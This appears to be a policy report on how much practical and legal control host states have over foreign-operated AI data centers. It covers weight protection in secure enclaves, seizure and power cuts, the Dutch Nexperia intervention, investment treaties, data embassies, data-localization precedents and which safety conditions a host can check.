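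| American cloud with keys that the government holds | Possibly the operator, unless it uses enclaves | The developer, and possibly the operator | The operator, or the government by withdrawing its keys |
| Cloud run by a local partner | Possibly the local partner | Depends on the model and contract | The local partner; the American supplier can stop updates |
| Closed model in enclaves on government premises | The government | Only the developer | The government by cutting power, the developer by refusing the key |
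| Downloadable model on the government's own machines | The government | Anyone | The government |

A data center with no outside connection can't fetch a decryption key from a developer in California, so the key must be stored on site. The developer could place it in sealed hardware, but would then be unable to refuse a restart. A host that wants a closed model on a disconnected system is therefore asking the developer to give up much of the control that made foreign deployment acceptable. Developers may agree to this for a close ally's defense ministry but not for most other hosts.

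OpenAI offers governments local data storage and versions of its models adapted to their languages, but Meinhardt and colleagues note that buyers can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. Buyers can inspect and modify downloadable models, although the strongest ones are some months behind the best closed models.

### Protecting weights from the host

Developers have good reasons to keep a host from reading their weights. Anyone who copies a model can remove its safeguards and share it, and nobody can undo that. If a developer served users from 20 countries and each government demanded a key, the developer would have to trust all 20, and a thief would need to break into only the least careful one. Some hosts might also want the model for themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) argues that American companies can deploy models abroad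 more safely when they can verify a foreign site's security. Without protection for its weights, a developer might keep its best models at home, and the host would lose the investment.

But the same protection would work equally well for a developer with something to hide. Nvidia lists a malicious software package supplied by the model's own developer among the dangers its design does not address. Malaysia could not compare the weights running in Johor with the version the developer had tested for safety, or look for hidden behavior in them. The protection can also cover users. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts it as an advantage that a subpoena to the provider can't produce people's queries, but this would also hinder police investigating a criminal who plans an attack with a chatbot.

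The host has more ways to get access to prompts than to weights. In Nvidia's on-premises arrangement, the customer decides what to log, so if a Malaysian bank runs the model, a Malaysian court can order the bank to produce its logs. The hardware doesn't prevent applications from keeping records, so a host could require high-risk services to keep them, though this would reduce users' privacy.

The disagreement over weights is about whether an inspector needs a copy of them. An inspector can answer many questions about a model, such as whether it will help someone write malicious software, just by sending it requests without the usual limits. Searching for hidden behavior requires access to the model's internals, but an inspector could in principle run approved test software inside the enclave and take away only the results. The hardware might also let the developer prove facts about a model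 without revealing it, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes. The risk of theft is therefore a much stronger reason to deny a host state the decryption key than to prevent it from testing the model.

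## Seizure, power cuts and other physical force

If an operator refuses to hand over records or keys, the host's police can still enter the building, and the local grid company can switch off its power. Such force can stop activity at the site, but it rarely reveals what the activity was or leaves officials with an AI system they can use.

### What each power can do

The timings in this table are rough, because national laws differ.

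| Power | What it stops | How fast | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Nothing, unless officers remove machines or switch them off | Hours, once a judge agrees | What is in papers, staff laptops and local logs |
| Inspection | Nothing | The same day, if the permit allows surprise visits | Number and type of chips, who works there |
| Grid disconnection | The whole site, once its generators run dry | Seconds at the substation, a day or more at the chips | Which services fail |
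| Closure order | Whatever the order names, if the operator obeys | Hours to months, depending on appeals | Little |
| Temporary state control | Decisions by the company's managers or owners | Days or weeks | Company records, if the people who keep them cooperate |
| Expropriation | The owner's legal rights to the site | Months or years by the lawful route | Whatever the operator left behind |

A search works best when investigators already know a lot about their target. In September 2019, hundreds of German police officers raided CyberBunker, a data center in a former NATO bunker that hosted criminal websites, and seized its servers. A court convicted eight people in 2021. The police had investigated for years before the raid, and they were looking for evidence of ordinary crimes rather than the contents of a model sealed in an enclave.

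### Cutting the power

When a grid company disconnects a data center, batteries power it for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators commonly keep a day or two of fuel on site. At full load, a 100-megawatt site with full backup burns roughly 650,000 liters of diesel a day, about 20 tanker trucks' worth. Police at the gate can turn back fuel trucks, so the generators only delay the shutdown.

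Some data centers draw little power from the grid because they have their own power plants next door. Brookings describes these plants as a promising way around slow grid connections and notes that American developers are adding them faster than developers in most other large economies. If the practice spreads to host states, officials there will have to cut off a site's gas supply as well as its grid power to shut it down.

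A day's delay gives the operator plenty of time to move the work abroad. For the 400-billion-weight model in the Johor example, a training checkpoint might take up 5 terabytes, because it includes other numbers that the run needs to resume. Copying it over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take under seven minutes. Finding free chips is harder. A provider with spare servers in Singapore could redirect Malaysian users' requests there almost immediately, while a training run on 30,000 chips might wait weeks for a cluster of that size. A power cut is therefore more effective against training than against inference, though the developer may still finish the run somewhere else.

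Cutting the power also destroys evidence. Running programs and decrypted data, which on an ordinary server may include readable model weights, are held in memory that is lost soon after the electricity stops. Officials therefore have reason to keep a site running while they find out what it is doing, though they will want it off at once if they are frightened of what it is doing.

A host could partly avoid this dilemma by ordering telecom carriers to disconnect the site first. Engineers abroad could then no longer wipe disks or move jobs. Machines already running would usually continue, so officers could search a live site with the local technicians. The host would have to find every link, including any satellite dish. In a shared cloud, disconnecting the site would also cut off every bank and hospital that relies on it.

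### A seizure, step by step

If Malaysia seized a site in Johor with 8,000 H100s from its American operator, police would escort the staff out and post guards. Engineers in Seattle would notice within minutes. If nobody had cut the network, they would disable the local accounts and delete the keys to the site's disks, making the customers' files unreadable. Any model running in an enclave would stop for good at its next restart, because the developer would refuse to send the key.

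Malaysia's engineers then try to use the servers. These are set up to take instructions from the operator's control plane, so the engineers have to erase them and install other software. With standard Nvidia servers, a skilled team could probably manage this in a few weeks, since Nvidia's basic software and many good models are free to download. Chips that Amazon and Google designed for their own clouds would be much harder to use without those companies' help.

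After a seizure, Malaysia would soon struggle to get spare parts. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and hardware caused most of them. Suppliers would be reluctant to repair the seized machines, partly because American rules can penalize anyone who services chips that changed hands without a required licence. Malaysia could strip some servers to fix others, but it would gradually lose capacity. It would also have to guard the H100s, which Brookings notes are portable enough to smuggle.

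After a seizure, Malaysia might have several thousand working chips running a downloadable model. That would be useful to a country whose universities have few chips, and it is the best argument that seizure can yield a capability. But Malaysia could have obtained much the same by requiring the operator to rent out computer time, without losing its supply of new chips. Seizure also would not give it the closed model that the site had been running.

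### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

No host state seems to have seized a large foreign AI data center. The closest recent precedent is the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech has controlled since 2019. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines that cut and package them.

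In June 2025, American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). The first reports that money, technology and knowledge were moving to a foreign company that Zhang controlled came on September 18, the economic affairs minister, Karremans, wrote in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). On September 30 Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no Dutch government had invoked since 1952.

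The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia, its future in Europe or Europe's supply of chips. Normal production could continue. In a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister, Karremans, rejected press descriptions of a takeover and called the state a supervisor.

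The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies, took the stronger measures after several Nexperia directors went to it on October 1. Within two weeks it had suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents this as regular company law, completely separate from the minister's order.

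China retaliated four days after the order by requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda halted some production, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Supplies began to recover after the United States and China reached a trade deal. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it, but Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

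Karremans says that without the intervention, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. He may be right about the danger, but it is hard to credit the order with averting it, because the court acted within two days. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the Volt party asked whether the order would have been enough without the court's decision. Karremans gave the court's measures as one reason he could safely suspend the order.

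The dispute has since split the company, and each half has little access to the other's information. Nexperia's court-appointed managers acknowledge that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia says it got no substantive response to its requests for those subsidiaries' financial data, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Wingtech's auditor refused to approve the 2025 accounts because Wingtech had lost access to the systems of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China.

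Wingtech and Nexperia have both gone to court. A Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan (about US$300 million) of assets held by Nexperia and its equipment business, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026), which uses Singapore dollars in its headline. Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain. On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million for violations, and let the managers look for new investors. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

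### How far the precedent carries over

The Dutch court could act at group level because Nexperia's headquarters was in the Netherlands. A hyperscaler's company in Johor is usually a subsidiary. If a Malaysian court put its shares under a trustee, the trustee would control leases, servers and employment contracts, but the software and the engineers who run it would remain with the parent in the United States. The trustee would be in a worse position than Nexperia's Dutch managers, whose European factories at least had staff who knew how to make wafers.

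The host also has much less time to act at a data center. The Dutch minister took 12 days to go from the first reports to an order, which was fast for a government and probably fast enough to stop someone from moving a factory. A developer could copy its weights out of the country before officials had finished their first meeting. An order against transfers would help only if it were in place before anyone suspected anything and the host could detect a breach.

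The risk of retaliation applies more directly to data centers. China was able to put pressure on the Netherlands because Nexperia sent wafers made in Germany and Britain to China for packaging. A foreign-operated data center similarly depends on its operator's home state for software, spare parts and replacement chips. If the operator were American, the United States could respond as quickly as China did.

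State control works better where local people can run the asset. Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft after the war in Ukraine began (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A refinery can keep its workforce and buy crude oil from another supplier. The nearest equivalent in AI is a site where a local telecom company runs downloadable models on Nvidia chips, but a host has less reason to seize such a site.

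### What seizure costs under investment treaties

International law generally allows a state to expropriate foreign property if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. Compensation is usually the property's market value just before the seizure. For a typical 100-megawatt data center, that could be billions of dollars, and the host might not be able to keep the chips running.

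Investment treaties let a foreign company take such a claim to international arbitrators instead of the host's own courts. Whether an operator can do so depends partly on its ownership structure. The United States has no investment treaty with Malaysia, but an American company with a real business in Singapore could hold its Johor site through that business and rely on Singapore's agreements.

The Nexperia dispute shows how a claim might go. Wingtech gave notice of a dispute under the China–Netherlands investment treaty in October 2025 and by May 2026 was claiming more than $8 billion. Techzine reports that the lawyer Onno Hennis doubts Wingtech will win the full sum. Expropriation is hard to prove, and the Dutch state can argue that the court's measures caused the losses, not the minister's order.

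Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* sets out the legal tests. A state can expropriate indirectly, without taking title, if it causes a "substantial deprivation" of the investor's rights, for example by taking over management. Normal production at Nexperia does not settle whether this happened, since an owner can lose control of a factory that keeps working. But an expropriation claim looked doubtful in late 2025 because the minister had not yet blocked any decision. The treaty also promises fair and equitable treatment, which protects an investor's legitimate expectations. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) gives the argument for Wingtech that the Dutch government created such expectations by approving the acquisition. However, the 1952 law was already in force when Wingtech invested, and tribunals usually require much worse conduct than a misreading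 of domestic law.

The Netherlands might also plead necessity, but it would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril and had no less restrictive remedy. The treaty has no national security exception, although some newer treaties do.

A host state that wants surprise inspections, or the right to suspend a data center for breaking a published rule, should write those powers into the original terms, because an operator cannot easily claim to be surprised by a power that was in its permit when it invested. A suspension of a few weeks on those terms would probably not count as expropriation. Forbidding the operator from moving its servers out of the country could be riskier, because the treaty guarantees free transfer of capital, and a tribunal in a case against Pakistan applied such a clause to ships that the state had detained.

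### Hosts that give up their powers in advance

To attract foreign data, some countries promise not to use these powers. Estonia keeps copies of critical government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017. According to the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), the treaty gives the center diplomatic status. Luxembourg's police therefore need Estonia's consent to enter, as they would at an ordinary embassy.

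Few countries have copied this "data embassy" so far, although Monaco has also made an agreement with Luxembourg. The consultancy Gartner predicts that at least 15% of nations in unstable regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029 (Allan, 2026, *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*). Gartner's analyst Daniel Nieto distinguishes these agreements from ordinary cloud backups abroad, which remain subject to the host's courts and warrants.

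Estonia's center holds a government's own records. Several Gulf states want to offer something similar to foreign businesses, which matters more for AI. Bahrain was first, with a 2018 decree that can place foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers under the law of the customer's home country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. It would let a foreign government run a data center in the kingdom for its own use with immunities, or let an operator run one under a foreign state's law. It would also let an ordinary cloud company host customers' data under the law of a foreign state approved by the Saudi government. The United Arab Emirates has instead pursued agreements with individual countries, and in February 2025 it agreed with France to explore "virtual data embassies".

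It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has enacted its draft, or what legal rules the Emirati arrangements will contain. Nagraj (2026) reported in October, in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, that Oracle is opening more data centers in both countries and already offering "digital embassies". Without a treaty or statute behind it, such a product is only a contract, which does not stop a Saudi or Emirati judge from issuing a warrant.

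If a developer trained a model at a site with full immunity, the host could no longer lawfully search the site or demand its records. The host would lose most of its means of learning about the site, though it could still meter the electricity from outside. It could also still stop the site by cutting the power, but doing so would break the agreement.

Immunity also doesn't protect a site from attackers who never agreed to it. Since the Iranian strikes on AWS in March 2026, Oracle has been wary of publishing the locations of its new Gulf sites, according to Nagraj.

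### Threats that a host never carries out

Defenders of the territorial view can accept nearly all of this and still think that force matters. A host does not need to run the chips or read the weights if the operator cooperates to avoid losing the site. On this argument, looking only at what seizures achieve leaves out the threats that succeeded, because those never led to a seizure.

The argument is convincing for demands that are easy to meet. A full 100-megawatt site makes nearly $200 million in monthly sales, so even a 10% chance of a month's closure is an expected loss of about $20 million. Handing over a customer list or admitting an inspector costs far less, unless the home state forbids it. Brazil's dispute with the social media company X followed this pattern, although Brazil used its power over the market rather than over a data center. It blocked X in August 2024, and within six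 weeks X had paid its fines, blocked the disputed accounts and appointed a legal representative.

If a host state demanded the weights of a leading model, most developers would probably accept a month's closure of the data center, or a permanent one, rather than hand them over. Losing control of the weights could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the developer can leave the country.

The operator also has to believe the threat. The Dutch order lasted 50 days before shortages and diplomacy led the minister to suspend it. A host would face similar pressure at home if its own banks used the cloud it threatened to close. It could threaten a dedicated AI campus more credibly, because closing one interrupts few local services.

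Hosts could make their threats more believable by choosing milder measures, such as partial power cuts. Some grid companies already sign connection agreements that let them reduce a large customer's supply when the network is short of power. A similar clause could let a regulator limit a 100-megawatt campus to 50 megawatts until the operator produced its records. The operator would lose roughly half its computing but keep its chips and staff, and the host could restore full power within hours.

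## What data-localization laws have given host states

Over the past decade, many governments have used legislation instead of force to try to reach data held by foreign companies. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes data localization as confining data within a country's borders. These laws mostly concern personal data, but they provide the longest record of what a government gains when it requires foreign companies to keep machines on its territory.

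### What the laws can require

The simplest rule covers only location. A company can meet it by renting a server in the country, and its engineers can go on running that server from abroad. Other rules do more to give the government access:

- A local company must run the service and hold the contracts with its customers.
- The encryption keys must be in the country, with someone who can use them.
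- The company must record who its customers are and produce the records on request.
- The company must install equipment, or appoint staff, through which the police can obtain data.

Governments often combine several of these in one law, and all of them get called localization. That makes it easy to credit the servers' location with results that came from something else.

### Local operators in China

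China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires operators of important systems to store personal information and "important data" in China. Separate licensing rules reserved cloud services for companies with Chinese telecom licences, which foreign-owned firms generally could not get.

Fortune (2017) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) responded by selling some of its physical equipment in China to a local company, Sinnet, for up to 2 billion yuan (about $301 million). AWS kept its intellectual property. Sinnet runs the Beijing region, and another Chinese company, NWCD, runs the Ningxia region. Sinnet signs the customer agreements, sends the bills and receives the payments, while AWS supplies technology and guidance.

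A company must show a Chinese business licence to open an AWS account in China, according to *Amazon Web Services FAQs*. An official who wants to know who rents a server in Beijing can therefore ask a Chinese company, under Chinese law, for a record it had to collect. Johari's officials in Malaysia had no equivalent domestic source when they asked Washington for a list of chip importers.

Microsoft made a similar arrangement. It describes its Azure cloud in China as physically separate and independently operated by 21Vianet, which signs the contracts. Microsoft says an assessor authorized by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, has rated the cloud's security at Level 3 of a five-level national scheme. The ministry therefore has a formal role in judging the cloud's security.

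China did not gain the technology, and both clouds still depend on American software. IT168's *亚马逊云科技宣布在华三大能力升级 助力全球化企业智赢AI时代* (2026) reports that AWS's Chinese regions added 277 services and features this year, including tools for building AI agents. If Washington ordered Amazon to stop supplying software, Sinnet would have the machines and the customer list but no new versions.

### Apple's Chinese iCloud

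Apple's iCloud is a better test because Apple publishes how often governments ask for data and how often it complies. In 2014 Apple began keeping some Chinese users' data on servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned company. According to Fortune (2014), the encryption keys would stay offshore.

On February 28, 2018, Apple transferred its Chinese users' accounts, along with the encryption keys, to GCBD, a state-run company in Guizhou province. MacRumors (2018) quotes Apple as saying that it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the new rules to iCloud. MacRumors' *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021) says Apple had wanted to keep the keys in the United States, while Chinese officials had wanted them in China.

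Much of what outsiders know about Apple's arrangement in China comes from a New York Times investigation, *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi, 2021). It drew on internal Apple documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees, and reported that Chinese state employees physically manage the computers and that the encryption keys are in the same data centers as the data. Apple denied having compromised its users' security.

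The change of operator also gave Chinese authorities a way around American law, which forbids Apple to give Chinese police the contents of its customers' accounts (The Hacker News, 2021). According to Fortune (2021), the agreement made GCBD the legal owner of the data. The authorities could therefore request the data from GCBD, a Chinese company that the American ban does not bind. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* states that GCBD may have access to what users store and may disclose it under applicable law.

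In the second half of 2017, the last full reporting period before the transfer, Chinese authorities made 35 requests about accounts, according to Apple's *Report on Government and Private Party Requests for Customer Information*. Apple did not provide account contents in response to any of them, but it supplied other records in 31 cases. In the second half of 2025, Apple counted 441 requests and provided contents in 293.

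The earlier figure suggests that storing data in China did little by itself, since some of the data was already on Chinese servers while the keys were reportedly abroad. But the operator, the legal owner and the location of the keys all changed together in 2018, so it isn't possible to tell from Apple's numbers which change mattered most.

The arrangement has one surprising gap. GCBD's terms offer Advanced Data Protection, the setting Apple withdrew from new users in Britain after the British government's secret order. If it works as it does elsewhere, a Chinese user who turns it on should hold the only keys to their photos and backups. China may tolerate this because few people use the setting, or because the police can get much the same information from Chinese messaging apps.

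### Russia's fines and blocks

Since September 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia. It blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for not complying. Facebook and Twitter also did not comply, and in February 2020 a Moscow court fined each of them 4 million rubles (about $63,000). In July 2022, Russia fined WhatsApp 18 million rubles (about $300,000) for a repeated violation and Apple 2 million rubles. The fines were too small to change much. Russia's regulator said that hundreds of other foreign companies had complied.

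A second law, passed in 2016, came closer to demanding access by requiring messaging services to store users' messages for up to six months and help the security service, the FSB, decrypt them. Telegram refused to hand over its keys, and in April 2018 Russia tried to block it. Telegram moved among addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the regulator blocked millions of those addresses, disrupting unrelated businesses. Telegram kept working for most users, and Russia lifted the ban in June 2020, though it began restricting the app again in 2025.

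Russia's visible gains from Apple were very small. In the second half of 2017 it made eight account requests and received data in one case, with no account contents. Apple stopped selling products in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and AWS and Microsoft stopped taking new Russian business that month. The war and the sanctions explain these decisions better than the localization law does.

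### India's 2022 directions

India's April 2022 directions are the closest existing model for a register of AI customers. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, ordered data centers, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and traffic, to keep customer records for at least five years. The records include each customer's verified name and address, rental dates, assigned internet addresses, stated purpose and owners. Companies must also report security incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days.

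The directions required companies to keep the logs within Indian jurisdiction. CERT-In then accepted access in place of local storage, explaining that companies could keep the logs abroad as long as they could produce them within a reasonable time.

Several VPN companies promise customers that they keep no records, so they could not obey India's order to keep them without breaking that promise. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India in the summer of 2022, and Proton VPN followed in September. The servers were gone from India, but the companies stayed in the market, some by giving customers Indian internet addresses from servers in places such as Singapore and London.

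The large cloud companies stayed in India and have kept investing there. Microsoft alone announced $17.5 billion in December 2025. Business customers of cloud services expect to give a name and a billing address, so the new duty was much less of a burden for these companies. It isn't public how often CERT-In has asked for customer records or whether the answers were accurate.

### Vietnam's staged approach

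Vietnam decides case by case whether to apply its localization rule to foreign companies. Under a 2022 decree, domestic companies must store certain user data in the country. A foreign company in one of ten listed sectors has to do so only if someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law and the company has failed to cooperate with the Ministry of Public Security. The company then has 12 months to store the data locally and open an office or branch.

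Two newer laws took effect in 2026. A personal data law, effective January 1, requires companies that send personal data abroad to file an assessment with the authorities within 60 days of the first transfer. A new cybersecurity law replaced the 2018 one on July 1 and kept its localization requirement. The filings could give the ministry a list of which companies send what data abroad, which may be more useful than a server it can't log in to. It is too early to say how the ministry will use these laws, and no order forcing a large American company to localize appears to be public.

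Tanner reports in *AWS launches new Local Zone in Hanoi* that AWS has opened a Local Zone in the city, a small site that brings its core services closer to customers there. AWS may have opened it more because of demand for faster service than because of the law.

In April 2020 Reuters reported that state-owned telecom companies had taken Facebook's servers in Vietnam offline for about seven weeks, badly slowing the service, until Facebook agreed to remove more posts critical of the state. Facebook confirmed that it had reluctantly agreed. This is good evidence for the territorial view, since having the servers within reach of state telecom companies gave the government leverage over Facebook. The government used it to obtain censorship, and there was no report that it got users' data.

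| Case | What the law required | What foreign companies changed | What access the state gained | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, cloud services | Local storage and, through licensing, a local operator | AWS and Microsoft let Chinese companies run their services | Customer records held by Chinese companies; number of requests unknown | Neither |
| China, iCloud | Local storage and a local operator | Apple moved accounts and keys to GCBD | Contents of accounts in 293 cases in six months | Apple stayed |
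| Russia | Local storage; for messaging services, stored messages and help with decryption | Many moved databases; several large platforms refused | Little that is visible from foreign platforms | LinkedIn, through blocking; others mostly because of the war |
| India | Customer records for five years, logs for 180 days | Large clouds stayed; some VPN companies moved their servers | A right to customer names, owners and purposes; use unknown | The servers of several VPN companies |
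| Vietnam | Local storage and an office, for foreign firms only on order | Little that is public | Power to demand data; use unknown | No large company known |

### Did location alone bring access?

Brazil is a useful comparison because it has no general data-localization rule. After the 2013 revelations that American intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, her government proposed requiring companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but it dropped the idea in 2014 to get its internet law through Congress. According to Sandoli's *Annotated Bibliography on Brazil's Regulations on Privacy, Data Transfers, Access and Cybersecurity* (2024), Article 11 of that law lets Brazilian authorities demand any user data from a company that serves Brazilians, wherever the company is based.

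In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the article and decided that judges need not go through a legal assistance treaty. Baker McKenzie reports that a later ruling required internet companies operating in Brazil to have an office there, with a representative authorized to give information to officials. Brazil therefore requires a representative it can reach but lets companies decide where to put their servers.

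The table below compares Brazil with other countries, using Apple's figures for the second half of 2025. Many requests ask only for a name or address, so the last column is not a success rate.

| Country | Relevant circumstances | Requests about accounts | Requests in which Apple gave contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Apple's home state | 16,809 | 7,845 |
| Brazil | No localization; courts can order companies directly | 3,952 | 1,942 |
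| China | Local operator and keys | 441 | 293 |
| Ireland | Apple's European subsidiary, no Apple data center | 54 | 11 |
| Denmark | Apple data center since 2020 | 10 | 0 |
| India | Customer-record rules | 164 | 0 |
| Germany | A large market | 3,121 | 2 |

Apple provided content in response to only 37 of the roughly 11,000 requests from countries other than the United States, Brazil and China. Denmark, which hosts an Apple data center, made ten requests and received no content, while Ireland, where Apple has its subsidiary, received some. Ten requests are too few to prove anything, and Apple does not explain its decisions, but the comparison fits the other cases. The German figure shows that a large market isn't enough either, unless the government is willing to use it as leverage against the company's home law.

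Britain is missing from the table because it can obtain contents under an agreement with the United States, without needing servers on its own territory. Apple received between 2,000 and 2,499 British warrants for contents under that agreement in the same six months. Other countries can obtain contents through treaty requests, which probably appear in Apple's figures as American warrants.

Who holds the encryption keys still limits what a government can get. Between February 2015 and July 2016, Brazilian judges ordered WhatsApp blocked four times because it had not handed over data for criminal investigations. Internet providers carried out the last three orders. WhatsApp could not supply the messages because only the users' devices had the keys. A Supreme Court justice lifted the last block, calling it disproportionate. In 2020 two justices voted against letting courts suspend a service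 in order to weaken its encryption.

The cases suggest that a government gets contents when someone it can punish is able to decrypt the data and the company would lose too much by leaving. China met the first condition through GCBD and the second because it was a $55 billion market for Apple. Brazil seems to have met both with a local office and courts willing to block a service. Storing data locally may have helped indirectly, because local servers are easy to disconnect and because a company has a better argument that the American ban on disclosure doesn't apply to data stored outside the United States. Apple's 2017 report described the ban as covering contents stored in its American data centers.

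These conclusions rest on the requests that companies can count. Chinese officials might go to GCBD without Apple learning of it, so a zero in Apple's report means only that Apple did not hand over contents in response to a request it received. The FSB can intercept traffic through equipment that Russian telecom companies must install. Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet do not appear to publish any figures.

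### The case against these laws, and the replies

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, told Brazilian lawmakers that data security depends on protection against unauthorized access, not on location. Its members wanted to avoid the cost of local servers, but the engineering point is sound. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, similarly treats who holds the keys as more important than where the data is. A local copy can also add risk by giving thieves another site to attack. And if the law bars a company from sending its logs abroad, its security staff can find it harder to notice the same intruder in several countries.

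One reply is that storing data abroad has its own dangers. Brazil proposed its rule because of American spying, and American agencies can lawfully reach a database in Virginia more easily than one run by a Brazilian company in São Paulo. The US government accepts part of this reasoning for its own citizens' data. A US rule in force since April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries (Hoppe 2026, *How Do Data Sovereignty Concerns Force Tech Companies to Rethink Legal*). The rule limits who may receive the data but doesn't require companies to keep it in the United States, so it is closer than a localization law to what CCIA recommends.

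The objection about rights is harder to answer. Amnesty International's *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018) warned that Chinese law gives the government almost unrestricted access to data stored in China, without adequate protection for privacy or free speech. People who criticize the government online have good reason to want the encryption keys kept in California. Supporters of access reply that police need evidence of ordinary crimes, and that many criminals escape when a treaty request takes ten months.

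Both arguments can be right, because the danger of the same legal tool depends heavily on the host state's courts. In Brazil, a judge has to order the disclosure of private messages, and higher courts have overruled judges who went too far. An arrangement like GCBD's has few comparable checks. Companies that accept the tool in one country will find it harder to refuse in the next.

### How far the precedents fit AI

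The precedents fit users' prompts and chat histories well, since these are personal records much like the photos and messages in iCloud. A host state with many users could require an AI company to appoint a local representative who can produce these records, and Brazil's experience suggests this might work even if the servers were abroad.

Model weights, unlike personal data, have no natural tie to the host's citizens, and a developer that can serve users from abroad needs no copy in the host state. Malaysia could pass a law requiring a copy to stay in the country, but other copies could still leave, and officials could not use an encrypted copy without the key. Unless someone keeps logs, a training run leaves little evidence in the country once the customer has taken the weights away.

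India's directions are therefore a better guide than Apple's move to GCBD, because they made companies create records that might not otherwise have existed. They also show who would probably leave, since the operators stayed while some customers who valued secrecy moved their servers and kept serving India. An AI developer that didn't want to appear on a Malaysian register could rent chips in Thailand instead, unless Thailand had the same rule. Malaysia would still learn about the developers that stayed, but they might be the ones with the least to hide.

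A medium-sized host would have trouble copying China's cloud arrangement. AWS sold its equipment to Sinnet to keep access to one of the world's largest markets. Malaysia has only about 35 million people. The American chip rule of November 2026 would also let Washington block a forced sale of Amazon's AI servers there.

Even with its bargaining power, China has not obtained the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not support access from mainland China, so the American clouds there have to offer other companies' models. Apple conceded on its users' data to keep selling phones in China, whereas an AI developer would be risking its own model weights.

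*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares foreign AI suppliers with the oil companies that once held exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. It acknowledges an important difference in that oil must be produced where it is found, whereas companies present AI as something that can grow in any country. An oil state could eventually take over its fields because they could not be moved, but an AI developer that has yet to build can find land and electricity elsewhere.

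Some hosts have also limited their options by treaty. Malaysia and Vietnam belong to the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain. It generally forbids members to require companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business, with an exception for legitimate public policy. A rule requiring operators to identify large AI customers and produce the records on request, wherever they keep them, would probably be easier to defend than one requiring local servers.

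## Which safety conditions a host can check without the operator

A host that still has sites to approve can write safety conditions into the permits. It might cap a site's power, forbid large training runs, or require developers to test a model before anyone uses it. These conditions add little to an operator's promise to comply if the host has to rely on the operator to report whether it is complying.

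The table sorts the most likely conditions by how much help the host needs from the operator to check them. The host can check the top group alone. For the middle group, the operator has to agree once to let the host install equipment, perhaps as a term of the permit. For the bottom group, the host needs continuing access to records, software or staff. The confidence ratings are rough judgments of how sure officials could be in late 2026.

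| Condition | Help needed | Best available evidence | Confidence | What would defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | None | Meter on the site's grid connection | High | Power plants on site that the host doesn't meter |
| Ability to shut down the site | None | Control of grid, fuel and network links | High for the site, low for one customer's job | Work that has already moved abroad |
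| Maximum chip count | None beyond a legal right to enter | Count of servers, compared with import papers and power use | High on the day, moderate between visits | Equipment that arrives after the count |
| No training above a FLOP threshold | None at small sites, installed sensors at large ones | Power limit, or fast power readings | High at small sites, moderate at large ones | Energy storage, or a run split among sites |
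| Inference only | Consent to install sensors | Fast power readings, as close to the chips as possible | Moderate | Disguised training, or innocent work that looks like training |
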